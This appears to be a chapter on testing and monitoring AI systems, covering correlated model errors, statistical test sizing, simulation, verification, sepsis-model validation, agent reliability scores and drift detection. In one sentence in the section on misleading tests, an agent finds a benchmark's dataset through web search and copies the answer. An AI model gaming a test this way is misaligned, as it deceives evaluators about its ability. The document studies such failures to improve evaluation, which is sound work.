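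An invented example shows this pattern. Two firms are each hiring one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. A recruiter ranks the candidates correctly 40% of the time and randomly otherwise, while the algorithm ranks them correctly 60% of the time and randomly otherwise. If both firms use recruiters, one of them hires the good candidate in 88% of cases, because the second recruiter may choose the good candidate when the first doesn't. If both use the algorithm, the figure is 87%, because both firms reject whichever candidate it ranks last. Yet both firms switch, because a firm that switches while its rival keeps a recruiter raises its own chance of hiring the good candidate from 44% to 53%. The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If the algorithm ranked the candidates correctly 80% of the time and both firms used it, one of them would hire the good candidate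 in 93% of cases.

### How often language models share mistakes

Hospitals and firms that buy from different companies may still get models with the same weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

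The researchers also had 20 models rate CVs for simulated employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the harm.

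Newer studies have found similar overlaps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation based on correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. A buyer who checks only those pairwise correlations may underestimate how often all the models fail together, though 17 problems is a small sample.

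Different models do not always deviate in the same way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's deviations and Gemini's, compared with an average of 0.90 within a group of other models.

The size of the problem also depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two question sets, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But difficulty is itself estimated from the models' answers, so a weakness they all share makes a question look hard. The distinction makes little difference to a health ministry counting failures, because patients suffer either way. It matters a good deal for the remedy, because buying from another company won't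 help if a case is hard for every model.

### Whether diversity helps

In principle, models can be made more diverse without becoming less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research that found many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. The difficulty is finding models that disagree in the right places.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

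p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method of reading the models' judgements, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula, shared errors depend heavily on each model's own error rate, which is why the benefit is small. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept the same 9.8% of false claims with ρ at 0.36, and the same 8.2% with ρ at 0.26. If each model accepted 10% of false claims, the shared figure would be only 4.2%, even with ρ at 0.36. A buyer with a limited budget should therefore usually prioritize more accurate models over models from different families.

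Choosing models by how they behave works better than choosing them by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers with ordinary software. Answers that compress well together have similar structure. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random.

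That is a useful gain, but it leaves most of the errors. Voting can also do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models chose. Programs written by different models have the same weakness. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found that mixing models helped only to a limited degree, though more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

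### Caps, staged releases and manual capacity

A regulator could instead limit how many institutions rely on one model. Hedden and Raghavan mention a proposal by two other scholars to ban any one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. The effect of such a cap depends on spare capacity. Suppose neighbouring hospitals and temporary staff can cover for 50 of the 1,000 hospitals at a time, and each model fails on 1% of days, independently of other models.

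| Design | Days a year with a failure somewhere | Hospital-days a year without cover |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 4 | 3,500 |
| Four models, 250 hospitals each | 14 | 2,900 |
| Twenty models, 50 hospitals each | 67 | 330 |

A cap of 25% achieves little here because the failure of one model still overwhelms the reserve. A cap of 5% works well because the reserve can absorb such a failure. The benefit would shrink quickly if the models weren't independent. If a tenth of the failures struck all twenty models on the same day, the last figure would nearly double. Some of the twenty suppliers may also be poor.

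Staged release means giving a new version to a few sites first, then to more. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that deploying updates too eagerly can shift the data so much that retraining fails to settle, which is one reason to go slowly. Staging also catches ordinary faults. If 10 hospitals try a version for 30 days, and a fault strikes each hospital independently on 1% of days, the trial has a 95% chance of revealing it. If the fault strikes every hospital on the same 1% of days, the chance falls to 26%, because testing at ten hospitals then provides no more evidence than testing at one. A staged release therefore needs to last long enough to include events that might cause a shared failure, such as a winter flu peak.

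The remaining safeguard is staff who can do the work manually, and there have to be enough of them for the worst day. A national pool of 30 emergency teams would almost always be enough for the independent hospitals, but it would leave 970 of the hospitals that share a model uncovered if that model failed. Each of those hospitals therefore needs its own nurses who can still sort patients without the program. Nurses will lose this skill if they never use it. A hospital could help them maintain it by switching the program off for one shift a month, though triage would be slower or less accurate during that shift.

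### The case for one good system

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. Critics often object that a shared hiring algorithm locks the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A single algorithm is also easier to check for discrimination. They accept that several algorithms contain more information than one of the same quality, but point out that a single system could combine them and do at least as well. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone could build such a system in practice.

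Other research on hiring supports them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a market where firms share advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there is not grave. When Kim and colleagues simulated a full job market, applicants got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because those who got offers had more of them to choose from. Among the markets that used language models, firms made the best hires with the latest models. These made more similar errors than models picked at random, but they were also more accurate.

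These arguments don't apply well to hospitals. Because the number of jobs is fixed, rejecting one applicant gives another a chance, but nobody gains when a triage program misses a patient.

The stronger argument for a single system in medicine is that concentrated testing could make it much more reliable. Suppose 1,000 hospitals can either share one well-tested program that fails on 0.1% of days or each use a different, weaker program that fails on 1%. Sharing reduces the average number of hospitals with a failure from 10 a day to one. The shared program therefore does less harm unless a failure at one hospital is more than ten times as harmful when all the others fail too. Staff who can do the work well manually keep that ratio down, so one excellent program backed by trained nurses may well be better than many mediocre ones.

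But someone has to show that the program is that good. If its failures affect every hospital on the same days, it would take about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years, to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Adding hospitals wouldn't shorten the wait, because they would all get the same result on any given day.

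## Testing before release

### How much evidence a target needs

The eight years in that example come from a simple rule about what a clean record can establish. Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, independently each time. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

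(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure.

The rule gives discouraging answers for rare events. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied its exact version to driverless cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A death during the test wouldn't prove that the cars were worse than human drivers,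 but it would make the test longer:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 580 million |
| 5 | 960 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to test for, because people report about 77 per 100 million miles, and 4 million miles without one would be enough. Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, but only by running a service. Before release, a company can collect good evidence on injuries and minor crashes but has to support any claim about deaths in some other way.

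The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. A company that changes its software after 100 million miles has to start counting again, unless it can show that the change doesn't matter. If a tester uses 300 scans, ten from each of 30 patients, and errors on the same patient's scans have a correlation of 0.5, the scans are worth only

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55

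independent ones. A clean record then bounds the failure rate at more than 5%, not 1%.

Most targets allow some failures, and the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose the hospital's triage tool detects 184 of 200 urgent cases, or 92%. The lower bound with one-sided 95% confidence is roughly

0.92 − 1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200) = 0.89

so the result doesn't establish the 90% that the target requires. (A more exact method gives 88%.) The same 92% on 500 cases would be just enough. But a tool whose true rate is 92% will score below 92% about half the time, so a supplier who wants an 80% chance of passing needs more than 1,100 urgent cases. If one arrival in 20 is urgent, that means records for over 22,000 patients. A tool that truly detects 95% would need fewer than 200 urgent cases for the same chance, so a better tool is also much cheaper to test.

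Testing the tool on individual patient groups is harder. In a test on 100 urgent patients who need an interpreter, the tool would have to detect at least 90 to show that it meets the 85% minimum detection rate. A hospital that sees 100 such patients a year can't complete this check quickly unless it pools its records with other hospitals.

### Corrupted and shifted test sets

A large sample doesn't help if the test leaves out the conditions that matter. For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues reviewed 74 earlier works and surveyed 128 practitioners about what a robustness audit should cover. They stress that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type, so testers usually need several methods.

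The cheapest method is to corrupt recorded data, as in the camera and lidar experiments. Using the same cases before and after makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases whose result changes affect it. Suppose the triage tool detects 930 of 1,000 urgent cases from ordinary notes. After software fills the same notes with abbreviations, the tool misses 40 cases that it had detected and detects 15 that it had missed. It has lost 25 cases, or 2.5 points, and the standard error of that figure is

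√(40 + 15 − 25² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.74 points

The upper bound on the loss is then 2.5 + 1.645 × 0.74 = 3.7 points. The target allows 3, so the tool fails this check even though its measured loss is within the limit. With two separate sets of 1,000 patients, the upper bound would have been 4.5 points.

A shifted test set contains real data from another place or time, such as last winter's records from the second hospital. The changes are realistic, but many occur at once, so a poor score doesn't show which one caused it. Artificial corruption isolates the cause but may not resemble anything that happens in use. A builder should use corrupted data to find weaknesses and shifted data to check whether they matter. Neither method shows how staff will respond to the tool's alerts, because the patients in stored records have already been treated.

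### Simulation and rare events

Simulation lets testers create conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In 2021 Waymo's engineers rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in software and replaced one of the drivers with their system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids the mistakes that kill people now. But every crash in the set involved human drivers, so the test leaves out crashes that only a machine would cause.

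Simulating ordinary traffic wastes most of the computing. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out suddenly in 1 trip in 10,000, and that the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of those cases. The true rate is 2 collisions per million trips, and a tester would have to simulate 100 million ordinary trips to see about 200 of them. If every simulated trip includes the pedestrian, 10,000 trips are enough. The tester then corrects for having made the event so common. This method is called importance sampling, and in general

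failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over i of fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in condition xᵢ and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is how common the condition is on real roads, and q(xᵢ) is how common it is in the simulation. In this example p ÷ q is 1/10,000, and 200 collisions in 10,000 runs give 2 per million.

Another method, called splitting, works in stages. The software runs some ordinary trips, keeps the tenth that come closest to a collision, and restarts many runs from those near misses. If a tenth of the runs pass each of four stages, the failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and a few thousand runs are enough to estimate it. In 2023 Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at the moments that mattered most, and found that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

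All these methods depend on knowing how common the dangerous conditions are. If pedestrians really step out in 1 trip in 2,000, the estimate above is five times too low, and more runs won't correct it.

### Formal verification

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that were never tested. The simplest method gives each input value a range and calculates the resulting ranges through the network. For example, one unit of a network might calculate 2a − b + 1. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 1.5 and 2.1. The software repeats this for every unit in every layer. If the lowest possible final score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for anything else, no input in the set can change the answer.

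The ranges are often wider than the true ranges because the method ignores links between the numbers. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything, even about a robust network. Exact methods avoid this by treating each unit that could be on or off as two cases, but 40 such units can produce about a trillion cases. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks built to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding, each with 300 units. Newer tools handle much larger networks, though none close to the size of a large language model.

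A proof is also limited to what someone can define. An engineer can write down "no colour value changes by more than 8 steps", but nobody has a formula for every image that contains a pedestrian. Formal verification is therefore most useful for simple parts with clear rules, such as the reserve controller that only brakes or the software that caps an agent's refunds. Training methods that come with certificates, such as randomised smoothing, have the same limit.

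### Attackers who adapt

Even if a defence stops 99% of attempts, someone who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

A useful attack test therefore starts with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they can change and how many attempts they get. Testers then design new attacks against that particular defence because, as the prompt-injection results showed, resisting a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues group testers by their level of access: some can only send queries, some can inspect the model's internal numbers, and some also have its code, data and documentation. An outside team that can only send queries may miss a weakness that a determined attacker would find.

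Having skilled testers try to break a system is best for proving that it is not ready for release. If the testers fail, this shows only that they couldn't break it with the access and time they had. A company should report the testers' effort alongside the result, since two days without a success is much weaker evidence of robustness than three months.

### Trials at new sites

The most informative inexpensive test a hospital can do is to run the tool on its own patients. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, had provided it to hundreds of hospitals to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to *Widely used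 sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the US institute that supported the research. Of the roughly 6,900 stays with alerts, 843 involved sepsis, or about one in eight.

Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, which NHLBI misdescribes as "63% effective". AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the difference came from the definition of a sepsis case. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

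Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one study, scores at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. A trial at one new site is therefore a weak guide to results at another. But suppliers' figures aren't always too high. Epic's index for patients whose condition is getting worse averaged 0.79 at outside hospitals, almost the same as the 0.80 at Epic's own test sites.

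Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four health systems after each had adjusted the model. The second version beat the first at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. As of August 2025, Epic said more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

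The details matter more to a buyer than the AUROC. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. At these thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. The model also isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers the detection rate from 60% to 42%.

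The result also depends on whether the test counts patients or predictions. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. If the test counts patients, one high score before sepsis begins is a success. If it counts predictions, each score has to be right about the next few hours, and at the same threshold the detection rate at Michigan was 25% for sepsis within four hours. Counting patients shows how many the model will catch, while counting predictions shows how far a nurse can trust an alert. Both are reasonable things to measure, so a target should specify which one it means.

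Before showing staff any alerts, a hospital can run a tool silently, recording its scores and comparing them with what happens to patients. Such a trial costs little and avoids the feedback described in the last section, because the tool can't influence treatment. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the model for care. The live alerts may have made the model appear more accurate by leading doctors to order more tests and antibiotics, which the researchers used to identify sepsis. However, the rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

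### Randomised trials in live use

Accurate alerts don't help patients if staff ignore them, and neither a silent trial nor the four-site study measured whether fewer people died. A randomised trial can measure this because it assigns the tool at random, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the tool.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent example, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI program marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly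 cleared, was 98.5% in both.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. A program that found more harmless tumours but missed the dangerous ones would do badly on this measure. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed. Rare outcomes limit randomised trials, as they do road tests. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group.

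This is strong evidence for using the program in Swedish screening, but it leaves several questions open for other countries. The trial's comparison group had two radiologists read each scan, whereas in the United States usually only one does. Britain invites women every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. Other countries may use different scanners, have less experienced radiologists or screen women with a different mix of ages and breast densities. The benefit was similar across ages and densities within the trial, which is reassuring, but the trial provides no evidence about equipment that wasn't used in it. Women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, so later versions of the software are partly untested. A country with different conditions should start with a silent trial on its own scans, then run a randomised trial if the results or its way of reading scans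 differ much from those in the Swedish trial.

### Tests for language-model agents

A language-model agent can succeed at a task in the morning and fail at the same task in the afternoon, because its output is partly random. Testers therefore run each task several times. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain, two common scores use these runs in opposite ways. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then

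pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k is suitable when someone, such as a programmer, can check the results and choose a good one, but pass^k is the better guide when the agent acts alone.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed at the same task. For example, if agent A succeeds 90% of the time at every task, and agent B always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth, both average 90%. But their pass^4, the average chance of succeeding at a task on all four of four attempts, is 66% for A and 90% for B. B is also easier to make safe, because its operator can remove the tenth task from the operating domain. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested models in simulated aircraft emergencies and found two that each succeeded about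 59% of the time, but one passed all three attempts on 51% of tasks and the other on 43%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

Repeated runs don't replace a wide range of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + variance of a single run ÷ N) ÷ M

for M tasks with N runs each. Suppose success rates average 70% and typically vary by 30 points between tasks. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 4.6 points. Ten runs of each task reduce it only to 3.2 points, but 1,000 different tasks with one run each reduce it to 1.4 points for the same number of runs. Neither helps if the tasks don't resemble what users will request.

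Reworded tasks test whether an agent's success depends on the phrasing. A customer may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and the agent should do the same thing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and gave them five rewordings of it. They also made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data the tools returned. The tasks came from GAIA, which involves web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Most models still performed well despite tool failures and changed formats, but many did worse when only the wording changed.

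Their main conclusion is that reliability has lagged behind capability. Over 24 months of new models, up to mid-2026, their overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose a good deal. The way they measure consistency is part of the explanation. For each task, the score is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that passes all five. If a better model then passes three of the five, its score falls to 0.04. This is a sensible way to separate consistency from ability, but a flat trend in such a score doesn't mean that users encounter as many failures as before.

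Newer results are more encouraging. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 136 sets of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. To pass a set, a model had to answer all four questions correctly four times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts and passed 92.4% of the sets. The weakest was right 68.7% of the time and passed 18.6%. If the best model's failures had been spread evenly across the questions, it would have passed only about 70% of the sets, so its failures must be concentrated in a few questions.

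From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, errors on single attempts fell by about a third and failed sets fell by more than half. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, both fell by about half. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose software faults. It found that a stronger model solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases at least once than a weaker model did, but it solved 7–8% of cases inconsistently, compared with 32–36% for the weaker model.

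Reliability seems to be improving roughly in step with accuracy in the newest models, at least on short tasks. The evidence is weaker for long tasks. Kelly and colleagues tested models without tools on single questions, chosen because earlier models had failed them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered. Better checking could help, since Kirgis (2025) reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify an answer.

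Severe errors need a separate limit. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a catastrophe that happens 1% of the time. Small test sets can't rule out such errors. By the rule of three, if an agent causes no serious harm in the 26 τ-bench tasks they used, its rate of serious harm could still be 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 different tasks with no serious harm. An operator without that many tasks should keep hard limits on what the agent can do.

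### How tests mislead

If a test leaks, a system can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that has seen the answers to 20% of the questions and would get 70% of the rest right scores 76%. Agents can also find answers during the test. Kirgis describes one that came across the benchmark's dataset in a web search and took the answer from it. Kelly and colleagues keep about 80% of their questions private for this reason.

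Leaks can be harder to spot in medicine. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. A model can therefore look accurate while predicting cases that doctors already suspect. Testers can avoid this by using only predictions made before the doctor acted. Wong and colleagues did this for the second version, and its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

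A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 versions of a tool on the same 200 cases, and each version's true detection rate is 90%, the best will probably score about 94% by luck. The developer should therefore use one set of cases to choose a version and another to measure it.

An unrealistic disturbance can make a system look better or worse than it is. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps about 55% of their contrast, and one 80 metres away keeps about 9%. A test that lays an even grey film over the image might halve the contrast of both, which makes the near pedestrian slightly too hard to detect and the far one much too easy. Because a car must detect pedestrians from far enough away to stop, the test would exaggerate the car's safety.

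Rewording a question can also change the right answer or make it unclear. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 sets of questions after checking for these faults and for wrong answer keys. τ-bench also had wrong answer keys. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, accuracy rose and most agents' stated confidence matched their results better. Testers should have people attempt a sample of the altered cases before attributing a drop in performance to the system.

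The most dangerous gap in simulator testing is a hazard that the simulator leaves out. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A simulator that ends each run at impact can't reveal this failure, however many miles it covers. Similarly, a simulator that treats floodwater as a wet road can't show how a car would handle a flood.

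A company can look for such gaps by recreating real incidents in the simulator, including other companies', and checking whether the simulated car gets into the same trouble. It can also use the simulator to predict something common, such as how often the cars brake hard in rain, and compare the prediction with a few weeks of supervised driving. If the prediction is wrong for an event that happens every day, the company has little reason to trust the simulator's estimate for one that happens once in 100 million miles.

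## Monitoring after release and deciding when to withdraw

A hazard that testing missed will first appear when the system is in use and can harm the public. Operators therefore need to detect failures early and to decide before release which ones will lead them to withdraw the system.

### What to watch

An operator can monitor what goes into the system, what comes out, what happens to people afterwards and what nearly happened.

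| Signal | Triage tool | Robotaxi | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing temperatures, patients' ages | Rain, roadworks, dirty sensors | Seconds to hours |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged | Hard braking, requests for remote help | Seconds to hours |
| Outcomes | Deaths among patients the tool didn't flag | Crashes and injuries | A day to several years |
| Near misses | A nurse overrules the tool and turns out to be right | A car enters a closed lane and hits nobody | Hours, if somebody reports it |

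Changes in the inputs are quick to detect but are weak evidence of harm. If a hospital sees 100,000 patients a year and their average age rises from 51.0 to 51.3, the change is statistically significant but almost certainly harmless. Alarms should therefore depend on the size of a change, and monitoring should give priority to the changes listed in the robustness target. Monitoring should also track outputs by group, because a tool can flag more old patients and fewer young ones while the total stays the same.

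Outcomes matter most, but serious ones are rare and some never become known. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose a robotaxi fleet enters closed lanes 25 times a year, and one entry in 50 ends in a collision. The company would wait two years on average for the first collision, but it would have about two near misses to study in the first month. Language-model agents also have near misses, such as when a spending cap blocks a $5,000 refund. Nobody loses money, but the attempt is evidence of a fault that the cap happened to contain.

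A near miss is a good warning only if it has the same causes as the accident. Hard braking is therefore a doubtful measure for self-driving cars, because a car that no longer detects pedestrians will also brake less.

### Detecting drift when outcomes arrive late

Drift is distribution shift that builds up while a system is in use. It is easy to measure when the right answers arrive the next day, as they do for the triage tool. A breast-screening program has to wait until its next round of screening to learn which cancers it missed, and a lender may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted.

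One way to get an earlier warning is to work backwards from the outputs. Suppose the triage tool flags 90% of urgent patients and 20% of the others, and a share π of all patients is urgent. Then

share flagged = 0.9 × π + 0.2 × (1 − π)

If 5% of patients are urgent, the tool flags 23.5% of all patients. If the share flagged rises to 27%, the formula implies that urgent cases have doubled to 10%. But the share flagged would also reach 27% if urgent cases stayed at 5% and the tool began flagging nearly 24% of the other patients. The people monitoring the tool can't tell from its outputs alone whether the population has become sicker or the tool has become less accurate.

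To separate the two, the hospital needs some correct answers quickly. It can ask doctors to review a sample of records, including those of patients the tool didn't flag, without seeing the tool's results. With 10,000 patients, the tool would miss 50 urgent cases among the 7,650 it left unflagged, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged patients would include only six or seven of them. It would be better to sample more heavily just below the alert threshold, where most misses probably are, and add a smaller random sample of the rest. Without that second sample, the hospital would overlook a new kind of urgent case that the tool scores very low.

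A lender can compare groups of borrowers at the same age of loan. In an earlier group, for example, 2% might have missed a payment after three months and 8% after two years. If 3% of a newer group have missed one after three months, a reasonable forecast for two years is 12%. This assumes that the ratio between the three-month and two-year figures stays the same, which may not hold in a recession. Comparing the newer group's three-month figure with the earlier group's two-year figure would make a new model look better than it is.

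Once answers arrive, a running total detects a small, lasting rise sooner than a limit on each week's figure. The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. Suppose a hospital has 50 urgent cases a week, expects to miss 5 and wants to know if the number rises to 8. Each week it updates a total S:

S ← max(0, S + misses this week − 6.4)

The 6.4 lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. Three weeks with 7, 9 and 8 misses would take S from 0 to 0.6, then 3.2, then 4.8. If the hospital investigates when S reaches 10, false alarms will average less than one every two years, and it will detect a rise to 8 misses a week after about six weeks. If it instead waited for a single week with 12 or more misses, detecting the same rise would take about nine weeks. Delays in learning outcomes add to either figure, so a tool whose errors take three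 months to surface could do harm for over four months before the alarm.

Wide use shortens this wait for some faults but not others. If 1,000 hospitals pool their results, a rise that affects all of them will be obvious within days. A rise at one hospital would be too small to notice in the pooled total, so each hospital also needs its own check. At the rate above, the 1,000 hospitals could have up to nine false alarms a week between them, and somebody must have time to investigate each one.

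### Setting thresholds before release

Managers who choose a withdrawal threshold after an incident already know how it will affect them. They will find it easy to describe each failure as a special case, and they may sincerely believe it. Writing the threshold down before release avoids that argument, or at least makes it clear when someone overrides the rule.

An operator has three main responses to failures: restrict the system to a narrower operating domain, roll back to the previous version, or withdraw the system altogether. Restriction works when the failures occur in a condition that the operator can reliably recognise and avoid. Rollback works when an update caused the problem, but not if the old version has the same fault or the world has changed since. When nobody knows the cause, withdrawal may be the only safe choice.

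The rule for acting on uncertain predictions also applies to withdrawing a system. If taking a sound tool offline for a week does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a faulty one in use does 19, the hospital should take the tool offline once the chance of a fault exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. Operators should therefore often restrict a system well before anyone has confirmed the fault.

The trigger for rare events can be a count. Suppose the target allows one entry into a closed lane every two months across the fleet. A fleet that just meets this target would have three or more entries in only about 1.4% of months, so three in a month is a sensible trigger. This calculation assumes that the entries are independent. If seven cars follow one another into the same roadworks, they are evidence of only one cause, but they endanger the workers there seven times, so a company should count both sites and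 cars.

The conditions for returning to service need as much care as the trigger. A robotaxi company's plan might read:

| Trigger | Response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Three closed-lane entries in a month | No freeway driving | Known cause, and 600 closures passed without an entry, with a driver on board |
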